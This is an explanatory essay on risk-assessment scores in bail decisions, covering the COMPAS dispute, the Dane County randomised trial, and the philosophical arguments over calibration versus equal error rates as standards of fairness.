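
For detention decisions, the equivalent of a false positive rate is the share detained among people who would not have reoffended if released. This can differ from the score's false positive rate because judges release some people the score flagged and detain some it did not.

Suppose a court handles 100 Black and 100 white defendants who would not reoffend. In the first case below, the score flags 30 people in each group. In the second, it flags 45 Black and 24 white defendants, roughly the rates ProPublica found.

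| | Flagged | Flagged and detained | Not flagged but detained | False positive rate of the score | False positive rate of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Black | 30 | 20 | 14 | 30% | 34% |
| Case 1, white | 30 | 10 | 7 | 30% | 17% |
| Case 2, Black | 45 | 20 | 5 | 45% | 25% |
| Case 2, white | 24 | 16 | 9 | 24% | 25% |

In the first case, the score has equal error rates for Black and white defendants, but judges release flagged white defendants more readily and detain more of the unflagged Black defendants. As a result, Black non-recidivists are twice as likely as white ones to be in jail. In the second case, the score has a large racial gap, and judges remove it by overriding the score. Someone who audited only the scores would draw the wrong conclusion about the decisions in both cases.

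Auditing the decisions directly is harder, because the outcomes of detained people are missing. A randomised trial can partly get around this problem.

### The Dane County trial

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, and first reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which combines nine factors to predict pretrial misconduct. The judge at a defendant's first hearing received the scores and a recommendation only in randomly selected cases. In all cases, the judge chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail.

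A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), shows how random assignment makes it possible to compare errors. Suppose a judge sees the scores in 100 randomly assigned cases and does not see them in another 100. About the same number of people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, though nobody knows that number. If 55 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble in the group without scores, and 58 do so in the group with scores, the judge has imposed cash bail unnecessarily on about three fewer people in the group with scores. The other kind of error, giving a signature bond to someone who is then rearrested, can be counted directly.

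The trial covered 1,891 cases. According to *Man and machine*, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but the scores made no significant difference to false positive or false negative rates for new offences. This was also true within each racial group and for each sex.

The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence, because most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. In 54.1% of cases where the judge had not seen the scores, the judge chose a signature bond and the tool would have recommended one. In another 20.7% of those cases, the judge chose a signature bond when the tool would have recommended cash bail.

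The trial is strong evidence against a large effect in Dane County, but it can't rule out a small one. If the cases were split evenly and an error rate was about 20%, the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be about 3.6 percentage points. For a racial group with 400 cases in each half, it would be about 5.5 points. The choice of bond doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some people can pay cash bail.

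Results from less rigorous studies are more favourable. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If 50% of a group would otherwise have been incarcerated, that would lower the share to 39%. But the reviewers considered more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also found a lack of good studies.

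### Which decisions are better, the judge's or the tool's

In Dane County, judges who overrode the risk tool seem to have usually made better decisions than the tool recommended. Following the tool every time would have led to more errors and more unnecessary cash bail than leaving decisions to the judge, so the results do not support limiting overrides. This comparison is less certain than the trial's main result because the tool never decided a case alone.

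*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports that following a machine-learning model's bail recommendations could have reduced the jail population by 42% without more missed court dates. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to past record, so they jailed too many people accused of felonies and released high-risk people accused of minor offences. The 42% figure comes from a simulation that assumes judges always follow the recommendations, and compliance in Virginia and Dane County fell far short of that.

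The two results are compatible because the tools differ. The model in the bail study combined many decision trees and was trained on local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors.

Judges also differ in how well they override the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who received cases at random and found that some outperformed the algorithm. According to *Man and machine*, the judges who outperformed it were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although this was not a strong predictor of misconduct. This explanation is tentative because the study covered so few judges, but it suggests an agency could learn more by reviewing the reasons for overrides than by counting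 them.

Many bail decisions may follow simple rules even without a risk-assessment tool. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and finds that short formulas can reproduce most of the judges' decisions. In some cases, however, judges differed substantially, so the treatment of similar defendants depended on who heard the case.

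## Moral arguments about which measure of fairness counts

Neither American law nor the EU AI Act specifies which errors a risk score should equalise across groups. Philosophers and legal scholars have defended both ProPublica's standard in the COMPAS dispute, equal error rates, and Northpointe's, which is that a given score should mean the same thing in every group. Others think the choice between these standards matters much less than what courts do with the scores.

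### The person who will not reoffend

By ProPublica's figures, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. These defendants had done nothing to deserve a flag, which may contribute to weeks in jail. Some mistakes are unavoidable, but people who will not reoffend can reasonably ask to face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their race.

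Nobody can identify in advance which defendants will not reoffend, but the same is true of innocent people on trial. If juries convicted innocent Black defendants at twice the rate of innocent white defendants, few people would consider the trials fair just because guilty verdicts were equally reliable for both groups.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Hellman defends a related standard. She starts from the difference between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies, yet recommend rabies shots because the untreated disease is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making one pay damages. In both cases, the right action depends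 on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

When a score has equal predictive values across races, a judge can give a high-risk flag the same weight whatever the defendant's race. Hellman argues that this doesn't establish whether the court treats two groups fairly, which depends more on how it weighs false positives against false negatives. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent one, while airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist. In her view, a fair system makes the same trade-off for everyone, so it should not accept false alarms about Black defendants as readily as airport security does while giving white defendants the protection of a criminal trial.

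Her measure, error ratio parity, divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 1.60 for Black defendants (44.9/28.0) and 0.49 for white defendants (23.5/47.7).

Hellman doesn't think unequal ratios prove unfairness, because they can arise even if the court weighs errors identically for everyone. She treats the gap as a reason to look for two problems. The first is inaccurate data, such as arrest records distorted by policing, and the second is what she calls compounding injustice. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict accurately, but it keeps them in prison longer because someone else wronged them. The same concern applies to the education items in COMPAS if Black defendants had worse schools.

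Error ratio parity also has a weakness, since it can hold even when a tool's error rates are twice as high in one group as in another. If the false positive and false negative rates are 20% and 10% in one group and 40% and 20% in the other, the ratio is 2 in both. The gap in error ratios in Broward is also only modest evidence of a hidden problem, because the difference in base rates accounts for most of it. Hellman's stronger argument is that the gap shows how those base rates affect people, which gives an agency more reason to check those rates.

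### A score that means the same for everyone

The moral case for calibration is that without it, a court that applies the same cutoff score to everyone will detain members of one group at a lower risk than members of another. In an example from *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020), judges detain everyone who scores 8 or more, and an 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. Detaining a Black defendant with an 8 is then unnecessary 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The result is the same as if the judges had used an accurate score and openly set a lower threshold for Black defendants.

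This complaint does not depend on base rates. A score can be calibrated no matter how much two groups' base rates differ, so an agency can't excuse a miscalibrated score by pointing out that one group contains more high-risk people.

COMPAS fails this test when women are compared with men, because a judge in Broward County who detained everyone rated High would have detained women who posed a lower risk than the men.

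### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only common statistical criterion that fairness might require. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), he describes a prediction that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

Everyone receives a random coin and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do better.

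Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply, so that 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
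| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the research on fairness, and this predictor violates ten of them, including Hellman's error ratio parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. The impossibility proofs can't explain the violations because the base rates are equal in the two rooms. The error rates differ because most of the coins in room A are far from 0.5 and easy to predict, while those in room B are close to 0.5.

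A single fair predictor that violates a criterion proves that fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden still accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair predictor can have such bad effects that an agency should change it or stop using it. He would rather address those effects outside the predictor if possible. A city that worries about what a congestion charge costs poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a county could keep its predictor and change what it does with the scores.

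Several writers have replied to Hedden. *People are not coins* (2023), by Corinna Hertweck, summarises a response she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue, in the words of the subtitle, that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints". A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a recidivism score relies on what other people with similar records went on to do. A defendant, unlike the people in Hedden's two rooms, can therefore object that the court is judging him by other people's behaviour.

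Hedden acknowledges that race also differs from room membership. A room has no influence on which coin a person holds, but race affects schooling, work and contact with the police. He answers that one could randomly assign real people to rooms, with all the unfairness that shaped their records. The error rates might still differ between rooms, and the predictor would still not be unfair to anyone because of their room. This is correct about rooms, but it leaves open whether unequal error rates are unfair when the groups themselves have been treated unequally.

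Other critics question the special status of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring. For instance, the same degree grade may predict better work from graduates of one university than from graduates of another, but few people would call an employer who relied on grades biased for that reason.

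Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, denies that calibration by race gives a score the same meaning for every individual. Each defendant belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within all of them. In Broward, Black and white defendants rated High were rearrested at nearly the same rate, but the rate for women rated High was about 14 percentage points lower than for men. If a white woman is rated High, a judge can't tell from calibration by race whether to use the rate for white defendants or the lower rate for women. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

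Hu's objection undermines the claim that calibration protects individuals, but a racial difference in rearrest rates at equal scores would still be a good reason to investigate a tool. The objection doesn't favour ProPublica's standard either, since Hu finds the same problem in other group measures. Multicalibration reduces the problem by requiring calibration within many subgroups, though it can't cover every possible one.

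Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration. Every calibrated score meets it, and unlike calibration, it can hold together with equal error rates in realistic cases. If fairness required only Spanning rather than calibration, the conflict with equal error rates would disappear, but resolving the conflict this way would need a moral argument as well as a proof.

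### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a course with two discussion sections of 30 students each. The teacher makes some mistakes, and in both sections 20% of the Bs go to papers that deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
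| Papers that get a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that deserve an A but get a B | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

In Long's example, Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that a B is wrong 20% of the time in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long concludes that a difference between groups isn't unfair to either group if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other one. Equalising the error rates would mean raising grades in section 2 or lowering them in section 1, and fairness seems to require neither.

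Whether Filbert has a complaint depends on why the rates differ. If the teacher misjudged every A paper with the same probability, the two false positive rates would be about equal. They can be 10% and 40% only if the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers than those in section 1 do, or if the teacher grades the sections differently. If the papers differ, Filbert's paper would have got a B in section 1 too, and Long is right. Filbert has a good complaint if the teacher grades the sections differently.

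COMPAS resembles the first case because race is not an input. A Black defendant with the same answers and record would have received the same score had he been white. But if police would have stopped him less often as a white man, he might not have had the same record. Long's premise that nobody has a reason to prefer the other group is therefore less secure for race than for class sections, although the defendant's complaint would then be about how he got his record.

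Long also explains why equal false positive rates seem fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to take part, but have to turn 30 of them away. They should hold a lottery that gives everyone the same 20% chance of missing out (Long says 25%). Equal false positive rates resemble such a lottery, but a court can't hold one among people who will not reoffend, because it doesn't know who they are. It can equalise the rates only by using different thresholds for people who seem equally risky.

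Long allows that false positives can matter in other ways. If many people in a community are already in jail unnecessarily, each further mistake may do more damage there. That extra harm, rather than the unequal false positive rates, could justify a higher threshold for that group.

Error rates still have defenders. Hu cites a 2023 article by the philosopher David Gray Grant whose title calls equalized odds "a requirement of algorithmic fairness". According to Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error* (2025), the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, takes a middle position. The three consider equal error rates meaningful, but they would use any fairness measure only to diagnose possible discrimination, not as a target a predictor must meet.

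### How a calibrated score can be unfair

In Hedden's example, half the people in each room get heads. A predictor that ignored the labels and gave everyone a score of 0.5 would therefore also be calibrated within both rooms. (Equal error rates are just as easy to achieve with a useless predictor. Flagging a random half of every group gives false positive and false negative rates of about 50% in each.)

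Ignoring information is more troubling if it happens in only one group, as in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' example of a score that ignored white defendants' criminal records. To see the effect on error rates, suppose groups A and B each contain 50 people with a 20% chance of reoffending and 50 with a 60% chance, and treatment records show each person's risk. The county's program uses these records for B but ignores them for A, where it gives everyone a score of 40%. The county detains anyone who scores above 30%.

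| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 people at 40% | 50 people at 20%, 50 at 60% |
| Share who would reoffend at each score | 40% | 20% and 60% |
| People in detention | 100 | 50 |
| People in detention with a 20% risk | 50 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 60 of 60 (100%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 60% |

Fifty people in A go to jail who would have stayed free if they had been in B with the same records, even though the scores are calibrated, the base rates are equal and both groups face the same threshold. If the threshold were 50%, the county would detain nobody in A and 50 people in B, so a program that ignores A's records can also favour A.

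The scores here would pass a calibration check, but the problem shows up in both the false positive rates and the predictive values. This supports Hellman's view that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate, even if Hedden and Long are right that such rates are not unfair in themselves.

Hedden and Long both accept that fairness probably requires more than calibration. Long notes that a calibrated tool may be less accurate than it should be, or that someone may have chosen it to make one group worse off. Hedden suggests that a fair predictor may also have to ignore group membership and proxies for it. But that condition can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. Only a predictor that took account of the room could then be calibrated. In such a case, Hedden would be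 inclined to let the predictor use group membership.

Hellman also wants prediction programs to use race in a limited way. If unstable housing predicts recidivism among white defendants but not Black ones, a program could count it only for white defendants. She argues that American law may well permit this, though not different thresholds by race. The gain in accuracy would reduce errors overall and tend to narrow the gap between groups.

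### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem lies in prediction itself, which always assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate predictor of arrest will assign them higher risk. Removing inputs that correlate with race, or adjusting the results, makes the predictor less accurate and leaves the underlying inequality in place.

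Going back to human judgment would not solve this, because judges who estimate risk also rely on the past. Mayson compares an algorithm to a precise mirror and human judgment to a cloudy one. The experiments with online workers support her, since the workers' predictions had a racial gap much like that of COMPAS even when they did not know the defendants' race. However, judges need not follow a prediction when they decide, and judges in Virginia often showed leniency to young defendants whom their tool rated as high risk. Mayson's reply therefore defends algorithms well against human forecasts, but it does not defend a system that jails people because of a forecast.

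Mayson argues that courts should predict only the events that matter, such as serious crime, and should, wherever possible, support high-risk people instead of restraining them. If Broward had offered help with housing or treatment to everyone with a Medium or High score, the 805 Black defendants who got those scores but were not rearrested would have had little to complain about. The 993 recidivists of both races who were rated Low would have had a grievance, because they would not have been offered that help.

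Hellman agrees that this would make unequal errors less unfair, but expects it to be hard to achieve. Support can also become restraint if attendance is compulsory, because a person who misses an appointment may end up back in custody, as some people on probation in Broward did. Courts would still have to decide what to do about the few defendants who seem too dangerous to release.

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. The county would still have used predictions of future crime to help decide whom to jail. Defendants would still have had trouble understanding and challenging their scores, and detention would still have harmed their families and neighbourhoods. These objections concern what the state owes to every defendant and to the public, so comparing the error rates of two groups does not address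 them.

Narayanan calls it "effectively a category error" to treat fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm. What happens to people also depends on thresholds, appeals and the officials who use the scores, so he wants researchers to study the whole institution. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Mayson that asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

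If Stevenson and Mayson are right, the COMPAS violence score could not justify detention, since only 20% of the people it flagged in Broward had a new violent offence on record. Equalising false positive rates would then mostly spread unjustified detention more evenly across groups. However, answers to hypothetical questions are a shaky basis for setting a threshold, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results.

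Fairness measures are still useful under his argument, because a county that continues to detain people according to risk will make mistakes and has to consider who bears them. Narayanan thinks voters and public debate, not scholars, should settle how much disparity is acceptable.

### Where the positions part

Error rate balance concerns a defendant's chances before he is scored, and calibration concerns what a judge can infer from the score. A Black defendant in Broward who is certain that he will not reoffend, but has not yet seen his score, is almost twice as likely to be flagged as a white defendant in the same position. Once both have a score of 8, a judge has about equal reason to think that either will be rearrested. Long thinks only the judge's estimate counts as the defendant's risk of error, because a court has to act on what it knows.

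Aziz Huq, a legal scholar, would also count the effects on people who were never scored. According to federal figures that Hellman cites, about half of violent crimes in the United States between 2012 and 2015 had a victim of the offender's own race. Detaining more dangerous people might therefore benefit Black residents even if it burdens Black defendants. Hellman objects that a benefit to some people can't make up for unfairness to others. If an exam wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men, unprepared men who never took it may find jobs more easily, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. The benefits Huq describes could still be a reason to use a score, even an unfair one.

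The positions also differ in how much weight they give to a score's consequences. Long imagines a county that gives cash to people with high scores. In Broward, equal false positive rates would require thresholds of about 7 for Black defendants and 5 for white defendants, so a white defendant with a score of 5 would get the money and a Black defendant with the same score would not. Equalising false negative rates would also shift money towards white defendants, because COMPAS misses a larger share of white recidivists. This is a strong objection to the view that error rates should be equal whatever the consequences. It is weaker against Hellman, who thinks the moral importance of an error depends on how much it harms the person.

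The case for calibration depends on whether the score measures the right risk. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race for rearrest, but Long thinks it is probably miscalibrated for actual reoffending because of racially biased policing. If so, a judge who reads the score as the chance of a new crime may treat equal risks unequally, which is unfair by Long's own standard. Hellman thinks agencies should spend more on checking their data when error rates are this unequal. Mayson goes further and argues that if no available data fairly represent serious crime, the state has no basis for predicting it and should not detain anyone based on such a prediction.
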